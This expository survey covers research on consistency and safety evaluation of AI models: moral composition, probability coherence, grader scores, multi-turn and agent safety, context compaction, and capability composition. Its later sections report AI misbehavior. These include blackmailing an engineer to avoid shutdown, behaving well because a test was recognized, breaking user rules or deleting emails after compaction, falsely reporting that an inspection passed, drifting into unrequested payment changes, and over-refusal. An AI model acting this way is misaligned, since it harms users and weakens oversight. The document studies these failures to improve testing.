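People ask AI systems for some judgments that have no answer key, such as whether a friend has behaved well or how likely a supplier is to go bankrupt next year. A tester can still ask a model about the parts and the combination, and check whether the answers are consistent. With probabilities, an inconsistency proves that at least one answer is wrong, because probabilities must obey fixed rules. Moral judgments have no agreed rules of this kind, so an inconsistency is harder to interpret.

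### Judging a person by two acts

In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's judgment of a person follows from its judgments of that person's acts. Their benchmark, Moral Composition Arena, starts with 229 single acts, ranging from dumping toxic waste in a neighborhood's water source to pulling a stranger and a baby from a burning car. The model is shown two people, each described by one act, and must choose the morally better person. The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Every act starts at 1,000 points and gains points each time the model chooses the person who did it, with a larger gain for beating a higher-rated act.

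They then used 20 of the acts to make 160 profiles of people, each with two acts from different moral areas. The 20 acts cover five areas (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity), with an extreme virtue, a minor virtue, a minor wrong and an extreme wrong in each. The models chose between these profiles in the same way, so each profile got its own rating. Ten models from nine companies made 29,134 choices in all.

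If a model rates a person by adding up their acts, its rating of a two-act profile should rise with the sum of its ratings of the separate acts. It mostly does, and the sum explains 73% of the variance in profile ratings. But the psychologist Michael Birnbaum warned in 1972 that a sum will closely fit the ratings produced by almost any rule that takes every act into account. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared profiles that had nearly the same sum but different acts.

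In one group, each person had an extreme virtue and a minor wrong, such as the rescue from the burning car and having drinks with a colleague during work hours without the boss knowing. In the other group, each person had two minor virtues, such as giving a homeless person a spare sandwich and reminding a waiter about an unpaid bill. The average sums were 2,119 and 2,120, so a judge who adds would rate the two groups about equally. All ten models rated the first group higher, by 35 points on average (95% confidence interval 25 to 43). This preference is modest, since a 35-point lead in chess corresponds to winning about 55% of the time.

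Each profile takes part in only 15 comparisons, so the rating procedure could itself make an additive judge look non-additive. To check this, Zhang and colleagues simulated a judge that adds up a model's act ratings and always picks the profile with the higher total. When they put this judge through the whole procedure, its profile ratings rose by 0.97 points for each extra point in the sum, compared with 1 for exact addition. The real models' ratings rose by only 0.86, or 0.89 after correcting for the procedure. The procedure therefore explains only part of the gap, and the models' profile ratings differ less than the sums of their act ratings predict.

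The extra weight on extreme virtues is harder to verify. If an act wins every comparison, the results don't show how much better it is than its rivals, and its rating may be too low. A judge who just adds up the acts' values would then seem to give that act extra weight in a profile. When the researchers removed profiles containing acts that had won or lost every comparison, the advantage grew to 43 points. Acts that won nearly every time could still have the same problem to a lesser degree. The simulated judge doesn't rule this out, because the simulation uses the measured ratings as the true values.

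The experiment also can't distinguish adding from averaging. With two acts, the average is always half the sum, so both rules rank people in the same order. A third act could move the total and the average in opposite directions. For example, if someone who has saved two lives also gives away a sandwich, their total goes up but their average goes down. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a model would judge a longer record.

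### How people combine good and bad acts

People don't simply add their separate judgments either. Birnbaum found that when someone has committed two wrongs, the overall judgment is closer to the judgment of the worse wrong than a plain average would be. In a 1974 paper subtitled "Two rights don't make up for a wrong", Dwight Riskey and Birnbaum studied mixtures of good and bad deeds. The worst deed had the most influence on the overall judgment, and good deeds only partly made up for it.

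The models' judgments of serious wrongs fit this pattern. They ranked people with two minor wrongs above people with an extreme wrong and a minor virtue, although the sums in those groups were less closely matched. Zhang and colleagues also asked 25 people to make ten of the comparisons. People agreed with the models 91% of the time on the five where one profile had a much higher sum, but only 62% of the time on the five that set an extreme virtue and a minor wrong against two minor virtues. That 62% was not reliably different from an even split. All ten models favored the same person in each of these comparisons, so a company that polled several models on such a question would see them agree even though people are divided.

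### Is it a mistake not to add?

The philosopher Shelly Kagan argued in "The Additive Fallacy" (1988) that a factor's moral weight can depend on which other factors are present. Philosophers often compare two cases that differ in one respect, such as killing someone and letting someone die, and infer how much that difference matters in general. The inference works only if the factor adds the same amount in every case. Killing an innocent person seems much worse than letting one die. But if the person is a murderous attacker you can't otherwise stop, both may be permissible, and the difference may hardly matter. One factor can multiply another's weight, and can even reduce it to zero.

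Kagan was writing about the features of a single act, but the same can be true of several acts by one person. Visiting a lonely neighbor every week is kind, but it looks different if the visitor is also forging the neighbor's will. A judge who gave the visits the same credit in both cases would be mistaken. So a departure from addition is not by itself an error, and Moral Composition Arena doesn't establish whether the extra weight on extreme virtues is one. It does show that a tester who knows only how a model rates single acts will mispredict some of its judgments of people.

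*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) also provides weak evidence about how models represent moral conflicts internally. Reblitz-Richardson trained simple classifiers to tell moral sentences from matched neutral ones using only a model's internal activity. Each classifier corresponds to a direction in a 2,048-dimensional space. Six classifiers covered single moral areas, and 15 covered dilemmas that set two areas against each other, such as a nurse giving a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony.

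If a model represented a dilemma as a mixture of its two areas, the dilemma's direction would lie in the plane spanned by the two areas' directions. On average, only about 12% of the direction's squared length lay in that plane, compared with 4% for planes of unrelated areas. Reblitz-Richardson thinks much of the other 88% probably comes from a difference in style, since the dilemmas were short narratives and the single-area examples were plain statements. The models were also small, had no training as assistants, and made no moral judgments in the experiment.

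### Rules that probabilities must obey

Probability theory gives a definite standard for agreement. The chance that A and B both happen must lie within the Fréchet bounds, so it can't exceed the chance of either one. If the forecaster also gives the chance of B assuming A happens, written $P(B\mid A)$, the chance of both must equal $P(A)\,P(B\mid A)$.

Suppose an assistant puts the chance of a late delivery at 40%, the chance that the customer cancels if the delivery is late at 50%, and the chance of both at 35%. These forecasts pass the simpler test, since 35% is less than 40%, but the first two imply that the chance of both is 20%. The company therefore knows before any delivery is due that at least one of the three forecasts is wrong, though it doesn't know which one.

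Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed testing models on questions that people can't answer by checking whether the models' answers are consistent with each other. For instance, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. They found that GPT-4 sometimes forecast that a sporting record would get worse over the years, which is impossible.

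Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board changes nothing about the game. Yet doing so changed Leela's evaluation by more than half a point, on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), in about 0.09% of 200,000 such positions. A deliberate search for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many as random sampling. A system can therefore have an excellent record over whole games and still make severe errors in single judgments.

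Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured inconsistency by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. A set of forecasts failed if it was at least as inconsistent as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the "A and B" test on about 24% of question sets. It failed the stricter test with $P(B\mid A)$ on 41% of sets from forecasting websites and 66% of those generated from news articles.

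Results on the stricter test also tracked accuracy more closely. Across the forecasters compared, their correlation with actual forecasting error was 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on the other, compared with 0.68 and 0.54 for the "A and B" test. One possible reason is that a forecaster can pass the simpler test without knowing anything. Answering 50% to every question satisfies the limits on "A and B" but fails the stricter test, because half of 50% is 25%, not 50%.

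Consistency is only an indirect sign of accuracy, and stronger models may simply be better at both. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to obey a chosen rule. This made the forecasts more consistent on that rule, but it did not reliably make them more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

### How consistent are current models?

Recent models usually obey the simplest rule, that a conjunction can't be more likely than any of its parts. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) found that five models broke this rule on 0–10% of 50 items. But the same models failed 27–47% of the time on a test of whether their probabilities moved steadily in one direction as the evidence grew stronger. Cho and Koshiyama also asked 16 models for the chance that something would succeed and, separately, the chance that it would fail. For 14 of the models, the two answers added up to 104–117%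 on average.

Checking one rule at a time can miss contradictions that involve several answers. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) therefore searched all of a model's answers at once for the best Dutch book, a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. They asked 15 models about future stock returns, with every question in a separate session. One model gave a 40% chance that a return would fall in a lower range, 38.33% for the range just above it, and 81.67% for either range. The last figure should have been the sum of the first two, 78.33%. A bettor can buy the two separate bets, sell the combined one, and make a guaranteed profit of about 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

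The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, although the models' forecasting errors differed by only about a tenth. More consistent models tended to be slightly more accurate.

Most of the follow-up experiments used GPT-OSS-120B. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions about what two stocks would do together, the guaranteed profit rose by 0.24 cents per dollar. Adding questions can never lower this measure, since a bettor can ignore them, so they also compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely the questions were linked. The more closely linked sets were less consistent, raising the guaranteed profit by 0.10 cents per dollar for two stocks and 0.21 cents for two days. They each have one more equation to satisfy, so some increase is unsurprising. A tester who asks only about separate events will not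 see these contradictions.

Consistency also depends on what else is in the prompt. When the researchers put all 14 questions about one stock's next-day return in a single prompt, the inconsistency almost disappeared. Repeating the separate questions and averaging the answers helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were the same all five times. Adding a remark such as "my gut says the probability is around 70%" made the separate forecasts much less consistent. At least on these simple questions, this model could produce consistent forecasts but often didn't when it received each question separately. A company whose employees put related questions to the assistant in different sessions may therefore get less consistent answers than if they asked them together.

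### Answers that depend on how someone divides the question

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven newer models on questions with a hidden factor that they had to infer. In one, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and a newspaper says it won't. The model must judge from the newspaper's track record whether it is careful. The correct chance that it is careful is 25.8%. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless. The overall chance of closing must therefore be

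$$0.258\times 0.114+0.742\times 0.374=0.307$$

Potash asked the models for each of these probabilities in a separate session and compared the direct answer with the probability implied by the other answers. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. When the prompt stated every number and the problem was a plain calculation, all seven models had almost no gap.

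The gaps were largest for claims that were true only if several smaller claims were all true, when the evidence was given in words such as "usually" instead of numbers. For a probability near one half, the average gap on these claims was equivalent to about 4 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 6 for Opus 5.5, 16 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 20 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Haiku tended to rate a combined claim as more likely than its other answers implied, while Gemini tended to rate it as less likely. No single correction would therefore work for every model, and a fixed correction for each model would not help much either, because the gaps vary from question to question.

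A tester can use the gaps to find unreliable answers. For every model, the direct answer was on average 2.2 to 4.8 times further from the truth when the gap was large. This is partly because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. But the gap doesn't show which answer to trust. When the gap was large, the answer built up from the parts was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku. Over all questions, the answer built up from the parts beat the direct answer less than half the time for every model. These figures come from at most 130 comparisons per model, and the ones for large gaps from about 30 or fewer.

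### Believing each claim but not all of them

Yes-or-no judgments differ from probabilities because a careful judge can accept every part of a combination and still reject the whole. In the preface paradox, which the philosopher David Makinson described in 1965, an author believes every claim in their book but writes in the preface that it surely contains some mistakes. The author's beliefs can't all be true, yet each seems reasonable.

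Suppose the book makes 300 claims, each 99% likely to be true. On average, three will be false, and if the errors are independent, the chance that none is false is only about 5%. Someone who believes whatever is at least 95% likely will believe each claim and also believe that at least one is false. Similarly, an assistant may confirm each of 300 ledger entries but refuse to confirm that the whole ledger is correct. A tester who marked this as a contradiction would penalize the assistant for being careful. Asking for probabilities would be better, because the tester can check them against the rules above.

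### When majorities accept the premises and reject the conclusion

A group can contradict itself even if every member is consistent. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, which requires both that there was a valid contract and that the defendant broke it. They vote as follows:

| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
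| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each premise, but only Judge 1 accepts both, so a majority rejects the conclusion. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces the modern study of this problem, now usually called the discursive dilemma, to the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager in 1986. Christian List and Philip Pettit analyzed it mathematically in 2002.

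The Fréchet lower bound limits how few judges can accept both premises when many accept each one. If more than 75% of the judges accept each premise, a majority must accept both. With $n$ premises, a majority must accept all of them if more than $1-1/(2n)$ of the judges accept each one, a threshold of 95% for ten premises.

The group can vote on the premises and derive the conclusion, or it can vote on the conclusion directly. *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) calls these premise-based and conclusion-based majority voting. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) points out that when the conclusion requires every premise, premise-based voting leads the group to accept it at least as often as conclusion-based voting does. This is because a majority that accepts the conclusion also accepts each premise.

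A company faces the same choice if it has three models check each invoice. Suppose the invoice should be paid only if it is genuine and the goods have arrived, and each model gets each question right 80% of the time, independently of everything else. The two ways of voting then give these results:

| | Vote on each question | Vote on the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Valid invoice gets paid | 80% | 70% |
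| Genuine invoice gets paid although the goods have not arrived | 9% | 7% |

Voting on each question approves more valid payments than voting directly on whether to pay, but also more wrong ones. The better method depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The company should also decide in advance which result counts. Otherwise its records may show that a majority found the invoice genuine, a majority found that the goods had arrived, and a majority refused to pay.

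*The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) says it is unclear whether the problem is a significant concern in practice. In this example, the two methods disagree on about 10% of valid invoices. They would disagree less often if the three models tended to make the same mistakes, and never if the models always gave the same answers, but voting would then correct fewer errors.

### Do AI graders add up their own scores?

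Many tests use a language model to grade another model's work. The grader often gives separate scores for qualities such as accuracy, clarity and organization, followed by an overall score. *What makes the whole?* (Bhat and Varma, 2026) tests whether the overall score summarizes the separate ones, using four models to grade summaries, dialogues and essays under three prompts.

A weighted combination of the separate scores accounted for 76–93% of the variation in the overall scores, but the weights bore little relation to the ones people use. When the researchers ranked the qualities by how much each seemed to matter, the correlation between the graders' ranking and the human one was between −0.07 and 0.20, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The researchers also damaged one quality of a text at a time. Graders whose separate scores were consistent with their overall scores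 did not necessarily respond to the damage as they should.

Separate scores can predict an overall score very well even if the grader didn't add them up to reach it. The grader may instead form one general impression of an essay and give every quality a score near it. An essay with elegant prose and invented facts might then get 4 out of 5 for accuracy, and a developer who relied on that score would look for the fault in the wrong place.

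The design of the scoring form seems to matter more than the choice of model. In Bhat and Varma's analysis, the form explained 17 times as much of the variation in how graders combined their scores as the model did, so switching models may do little to help. A company that uses an AI grader can run a similar test on its own material by changing only one figure in a good answer, from correct to wrong. The accuracy score should fall, the clarity score should stay about the same, and the overall score should drop by as much as the company thinks such an error deserves.

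## Does safe behavior in single exchanges predict safe behavior in long tasks?

Many safety tests ask a model one question and grade one answer. When researchers let the exchange run longer, they find more unsafe behavior, often three or four times as much. The models' safety ranking mostly stays the same. Part of the increase comes from having more chances to fail. Long tasks also create new problems, such as the loss of an instruction the user gave hours earlier.

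### From answers to actions

One item in TrustLLM, a widely cited test of trustworthiness, puts the model in the role of a babysitter who can either expose the child to something potentially lethal or keep the child safe and entertained. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that answers to such questions are a poor guide to what an agent built on the same model will do.

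They argue that safety is a propensity, so a safety score is a claim about what a system tends to do in use. The riskiest way to use a language model is as an agent, in which a program called a scaffold passes information to the model, carries out its commands and stores its memory. A questionnaire can therefore measure safety only if two versions of the transport assumption hold. The first, scaffold-generalization, is that the model's answers about described situations match its behavior when a scaffold lets it act. The second, situation-generalization, is that its behavior carries over to the other real situations it will meet.

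Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young mainly criticize scaffold-generalization, starting with the difference in inputs. In their example, a model answering a questionnaire reads in a few sentences that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is then asked whether it would. The corresponding agent sees office chat about lunch, a fire-safety policy, a folder of files and an email that mentions an update to a new version. It isn't told which of these matters or asked whether it would copy itself.

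The agent also builds its own actions from tool calls or keystrokes, while the questionnaire offers a short list to choose from. The agent acts many times and sees the results, so it can adapt. Its internal processing differs too, because the scaffold prompts it to plan and gives it a memory, and its next action depends on its earlier ones.

The remaining premise is that these differences affect behavior. Models often change their answers when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning. If a model gives different answers to two descriptions of the same situation, at least one answer is wrong about what the model would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite experiments in which models that usually refused harmful requests in a chat often carried them out as agents. They conclude that testers need to put agents into realistic situations with real opportunities to misbehave.

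### Can a very different test still predict?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and say that whether scaffold-generalization holds is an open empirical question. The differences they list do not settle it. Psychologists accept a questionnaire about extraversion if its scores correlate with how outgoing people are, even though filling in a form differs from going to a party. Some of the evidence also shows only that agents can do more. In one study, a model with tools answered 27.3% of time-related questions correctly, compared with 3.9% for a similar model without tools. Tools change what a model does, but its answers about safety could still predict how safely it acts.

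They say a well-designed questionnaire may be valid for a model that only chats, and also for agents if somebody shows that it predicts their behavior. One way to show this is to take models that researchers have deliberately trained to have a dangerous tendency and check that the questionnaire detects it under several scaffolds.

Safe behavior in a test may not generalize to other situations, even when the test uses agents. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Anthropic's alignment tests found a 0% misalignment rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become much better at recognizing tests. When researchers partly suppressed its internal representation of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%.

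### Unsafe behavior at different lengths

Testers can measure the effect of length by running the same cases with different limits on the number of turns. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) did this with 13 models acting as assistants with tools. Another model played a user who pressed for something that policy forbade, and a run counted as unsafe if the assistant did it or made it possible.

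GPT-4o's unsafe rate rose from 5% with one turn to 11% with four, 17% with eight, and 22% at full length, which averages about 15 turns across the benchmark. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate rose from 12% to 41%. Stronger models had much lower rates at full length, with 4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 4.6 also had a 17% rate of refusing things it should have done, so its low unsafe rate may partly reflect general caution.

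The one-turn results were still useful for ranking the models, since no model with a lower rate than another at one turn had a higher rate at full length. But every model's full-length rate was at least three times its one-turn rate, so a company using the short test to choose among these models would have underestimated the full-length rate of whichever it chose.

Short tests do not always rank models correctly. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as AI companions, chatbots that play a friend or partner. A simulated user tried to draw out harmful behavior such as manipulation or control. The researchers ran separate conversations of one, three, five and seven turns in each of 1,300 settings, and the average unsafe rates were 9.8%, 19.7%, 25.1% and 28.1%, respectively. The table shows five of the models. Its last column gives the seven-turn rate calculated by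 assuming that each turn independently carries the same risk as a one-turn conversation.

| Model | 1 turn | 3 turns | 5 turns | 7 turns | 7 turns, if risk were constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.2% | 3.5% | 5.1% | 5.4% | 8.4% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2.6% | 10.3% | 14.8% | 18.5% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5% | 7.0% | 8.2% | 8.1% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.0% | 25.6% | 32.8% | 39.0% | 59.2% |
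| Qwen3-32B | 23.0% | 40.5% | 51.3% | 57.9% | 84.0% |

MiniMax-M3 had the second-lowest failure rate of the ten models at one turn but only the fifth-lowest at seven. Someone who chose it over Gemini 3.8 Flash because of its one-turn result would have picked the model that failed more than twice as often in longer conversations.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller rise in a test of 12 agents. On 180 scenarios, raising the limit from four turns to ten increased the unsafe rate from 43.3% to 49.4%. An episode ends when the agent gives its final answer, so the higher limit doesn't affect runs that finish early.

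The simulated user applies pressure in all three experiments, so these are not failure rates for ordinary use. The rates also depend on how the user behaves. In BLINDSPOT, GPT-4o's full-length rate was 22% when the user's messages responded to the agent's answers and 11% when they did not.

### More chances to fail

For nine of the ten models in CompanionSafe, the failure rate over seven turns is below what a constant risk per turn would produce, and for MiniMax-M3 it is only slightly above. Extra chances to fail could therefore account for most of the totals. Other causes are still possible, because failures probably cluster in certain settings, which lowers the total and could hide a growing risk elsewhere.

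Of the seven-turn conversations that became unsafe, 16% first did so at turn 1, 40% at turns 2 or 3, 28% at turns 4 or 5, and 16% at turns 6 or 7. The risk therefore rose after the first turn and later fell. About 4.6% of all seven-turn conversations became unsafe at the first turn, compared with 9.8% of the one-turn conversations, perhaps because the simulated user pushes harder when it has a single message. If so, a one-turn test does not accurately measure even the first turn of a long conversation.

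Repeating a test from a fresh start gives the system more chances to fail but no longer a history to work from. Asif and colleagues report that GPT-4o failed 23% of cases in a single run and 42% at least once in five runs. If every case had an independent 23% chance of failing in each run, the second figure would have been 73%, so the failures cluster in certain cases, as they did in the business tasks.

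A single-turn test can help with this mechanism, because the union bound converts a failure rate per turn into an upper limit on the failure rate for the whole conversation. But the limit holds only if the rate per turn does not rise in later turns. Asif and colleagues report the timing of 16 unsafe runs. None failed in the first four turns, and only half had failed by turn 11.

### A history that changes the next decision

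A later turn can be riskier because of what came before it. In the running-total experiment described earlier, models made more arithmetic mistakes after seeing their own wrong answers. Similarly, some agents in BLINDSPOT correctly refused a request and then complied as the conversation went on, so a test that stopped at the refusal would have scored them as safe.

Jia and colleagues describe an agent that handled building permits. It looked up the records for one building, which showed that a fire-safety inspection was still pending. On the next turn, it wrote that it had found nothing to block the permit. On the following turn, with the user pressing it about a deadline, it closed the case as if the building had passed every inspection. In a questionnaire, the agent would read in plain words that the inspection was pending and then decide whether to close the permit, which is much easier.

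A tester can catch some of the failures that occur in long tasks by placing a long history before a question and grading the one reply. But a history that a careful person wrote lacks the mistakes the agent would have made itself.

### When a summary drops the rule

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a session approaches the limit, the software often replaces the earlier text with a summary, a step called compaction. Because the summary is meant to let the model continue the task, it tends to include the goal, the progress and the next steps, but it may omit an instruction such as "ask me before paying anything over $1,000".

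Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested this with an agent that reviewed an inbox and suggested emails to delete. The user told it not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. Afterwards the user sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorize any deletion, and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had omitted the instruction in 28 of those 30. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, possibly because a summary can also change the task. In one session shown in the paper, the summary turned a request for suggestions into a job of deleting promotional emails and spam.

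In this experiment, the message to continue came only after compaction, so the summary was not the only thing that changed. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) made a cleaner comparison by giving agents the same forbidden request with and without compaction. Seven models had to follow rules such as a $100 limit on purchases. With the full history in view, none broke a rule. After compaction, they broke rules 30% of the time on average, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5.

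Chen then swapped the summaries between models. GLM-5.1 broke 7% of the company-specific rules when it worked from its own summary and 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Its good behavior depended on the quality of its summaries, which a safety test of its answers alone would not have revealed. In another check on GLM-5.1, removing the rule from a summary produced violations 60% of the time, and restoring it reduced them to zero.

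The kind of rule also mattered. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company policies, but by only 6 points for norms that models usually follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. A general safety questionnaire mostly covers such norms. The invoice assistant's approval limit is an arbitrary company policy, which the model has no reason to follow except that the company told it to.

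Chen's summaries were very short, which makes the problem worse. Violations rose from 7% to 28% as the limit on a summary's length fell from 300 words to 15. Wang and colleagues inserted instructions into long sessions and found that summaries kept only 17% of them. However, they had built many of these sessions by joining unrelated conversations, which makes it harder for a summary to pick out one instruction. In 126 coding sessions that had not been joined this way and had instructions from real users, no method kept more than 28.6%. Cutting the sessions to a tenth of their length raised retention to about 90% in one of the settings.

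*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) points out that earlier studies had not measured how compaction affects leading models on realistic long tasks. It also notes that much of the context in real sessions consists of user instructions that exist nowhere else. A benchmark that keeps its rules in a file the agent can reread may therefore miss the problem.

Testing the summarizer can reveal a lost instruction, which no single-turn test of the agent can do. Chen had three AI judges check whether the rule had survived in 81 summaries. Agents never broke the rule in the 18 cases where it survived, but they broke it in 40% of the 63 where it did not. A company can check whether its own rules survive compaction, or put them where compaction does not reach. In Chen's tests, compaction caused no extra violations when the rules were in the system message, which the software preserved.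 Adding the rule again after every compaction brought violations to zero.

### Drift, and harm that no single step contains

An agent may also drift from its goal while all its instructions are still in its context. *AgentDoG2* (2026) describes how this can happen without an attacker. Over dozens of steps, an agent may misjudge its progress, run into obstacles and create new subgoals, until those subgoals override the limits the user set. For example, an assistant asked to reconcile last month's invoices might find a discrepancy, decide to correct the supplier's records and change payment details without being asked.

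Jia and colleagues found unsafe behavior in 67.7% of episodes designed to test drift from the original objective, compared with 47.1% across all kinds of risk. Those episodes lasted at most four turns, and a simulated user pushed the agent off course, so they may not resemble the slow drift of an agent working alone. Many other tests are just as short. *AgentDoG2* compared six existing sets of recorded agent runs for safety testing, which averaged 1.5 to 7 tool calls per run, with its own set, which averages 49.

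A tester can look for drift only by letting the agent choose its own steps. Supplying the situation at each step, as a questionnaire does, brings the agent back on course each time.

Sometimes every step is acceptable and only the sequence does harm. Suppose a supplier sends two $600 invoices for one purchase. Each is below the approval limit, but the company meant the limit to apply to the whole purchase. Someone with bad intentions can exploit the same weakness by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking ones.

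An agent can also cause harm by leaving out a step. *AgentDoG2* gives the example of an agent that has to revoke temporary access after a job. The agent grants the access correctly and does nothing wrong afterwards, except that it never revokes the access. A grader who sees one action at a time cannot catch this, even if the histories are realistic and the grader judges every action correctly. The grader has to see the whole run and know what should have happened by the end.

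### Does safety training carry over to long tasks?

Developers face a similar problem in safety training because they train models on a limited set of examples. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that most safety training compares short text answers and may therefore fail to shape what agents do. Anthropic has tested this possibility on its own models.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a test in which a model works as an agent in a fictional company and can misbehave to reach its goal, for example by blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. Claude 4 models sometimes did so. They concluded that this behavior was largely due to gaps in safety training, since nearly all of that training had consisted of chats without tools.

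Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to the test, with example answers in which the assistant always behaved well, reduced misbehavior on the test only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the answers also explained the values behind the choice, and to about 1% with almost three times as much of this material.

Another kind of training used examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, with no tools and no threat to the assistant itself. About 3 million tokens (units of text somewhat shorter than a word) of these examples achieved the same improvement as 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. The misbehavior rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the principles Anthropic wrote for it.

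Training on cases like the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did best in the audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained partly on dilemmas like the test, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. It had trained on similar cases and could often detect that it was in a test, and either could explain its good score without good character.

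These results partly support Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, because ordinary chat training had not been enough to make the agents safe. But they also show that training in chats can change what an agent does. Adding descriptions of tools to chat training helped a little too, even though the tasks never required the tools. Most of the experiments used small and medium-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues say they do not know how well the methods will work on more capable ones.

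Training aimed at benchmarks can sometimes improve behavior beyond them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods improved results on the targeted benchmarks, on a benchmark the agents had not trained for, and in multi-turn audits. Unlike the simplest training on test-like dilemmas, these methods had to improve several benchmarks at once, which may have made a narrow fix less likely. Anthropic notes that such audits are only proxies for misbehavior in real use, and that nobody tested whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks.

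Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Newer agents still misbehave in some situations. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* presents four case studies from the summer of 2026 of misbehavior by leading models from several developers, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

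If a company trains its assistant on 500 cases of the approval rule and then tests it on 100 more of the same kind, a perfect score may show only that the assistant has learned to recognize such cases. A better test would include a case where the rule applies in the middle of a long session, in a form that the training never used.

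## When do guarantees on the parts add up to a guarantee on the whole?

Good evidence that each AI agent in a group is safe alone does not generally show that the group is safe. Computer scientists, cryptographers and safety engineers have worked out conditions under which it does, for particular kinds of guarantee. A good test score is not enough to meet most of these conditions, because each part's guarantee has to hold in every situation that the other parts can create.

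### Two safe agents that are unsafe together

Suppose the company splits the invoice assistant's job between two agents. One can change a supplier's bank details but can't send money. The other can send money, but only to the account on file. Neither agent alone can pay an account of its own choosing, but together they can, because the first can enter a new account number and the second can then pay it.

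Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, turns this pattern into a theorem. Let $u_1$ be the ability to change bank details, $u_2$ the ability to pay, and $f$ the forbidden ability to pay any account. The only rule is that $u_1$ and $u_2$ together unlock $f$. The closure of a set of capabilities, written cl, is everything an agent can reach by applying the rules until nothing new appears. Then

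$$\text{cl}(\{u_1\})=\{u_1\},\qquad \text{cl}(\{u_2\})=\{u_2\},\qquad \text{cl}(\{u_1,u_2\})=\{u_1,u_2,f\}$$

The pair is unsafe even though each agent is safe on its own, so the safety of each agent isn't enough to prove that the pair is safe.

The failure can occur only if some rule has at least two preconditions, which is called an AND-rule. If every rule had only one precondition, any capability the pair could reach would trace back, rule by rule, to a single starting capability. The agent with that starting capability could have reached the same capability alone, and a separate check of that agent would have found the problem.

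*Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) restates the theorem in Datalog, a logical language whose programs are lists of if-then rules. A program with the single rule $p_1\wedge p_2\Rightarrow q$ is enough, since neither $p_1$ nor $p_2$ yields $q$ alone, but the two together do. Contrary to the paper's claim, not every system with AND-rules has this problem. An AND-rule does no harm if it leads to nothing forbidden. And if every agent with one precondition can get the other, the separate checks would fail, so they would not give false assurance.

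The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but a company that knows all the rules can check a particular group of agents. It pools their capabilities and computes the closure, which takes little time even for a long list of rules. It could also list the minimal unsafe sets, which are unsafe combinations that become safe if any one capability is removed. A group is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include one of these sets.

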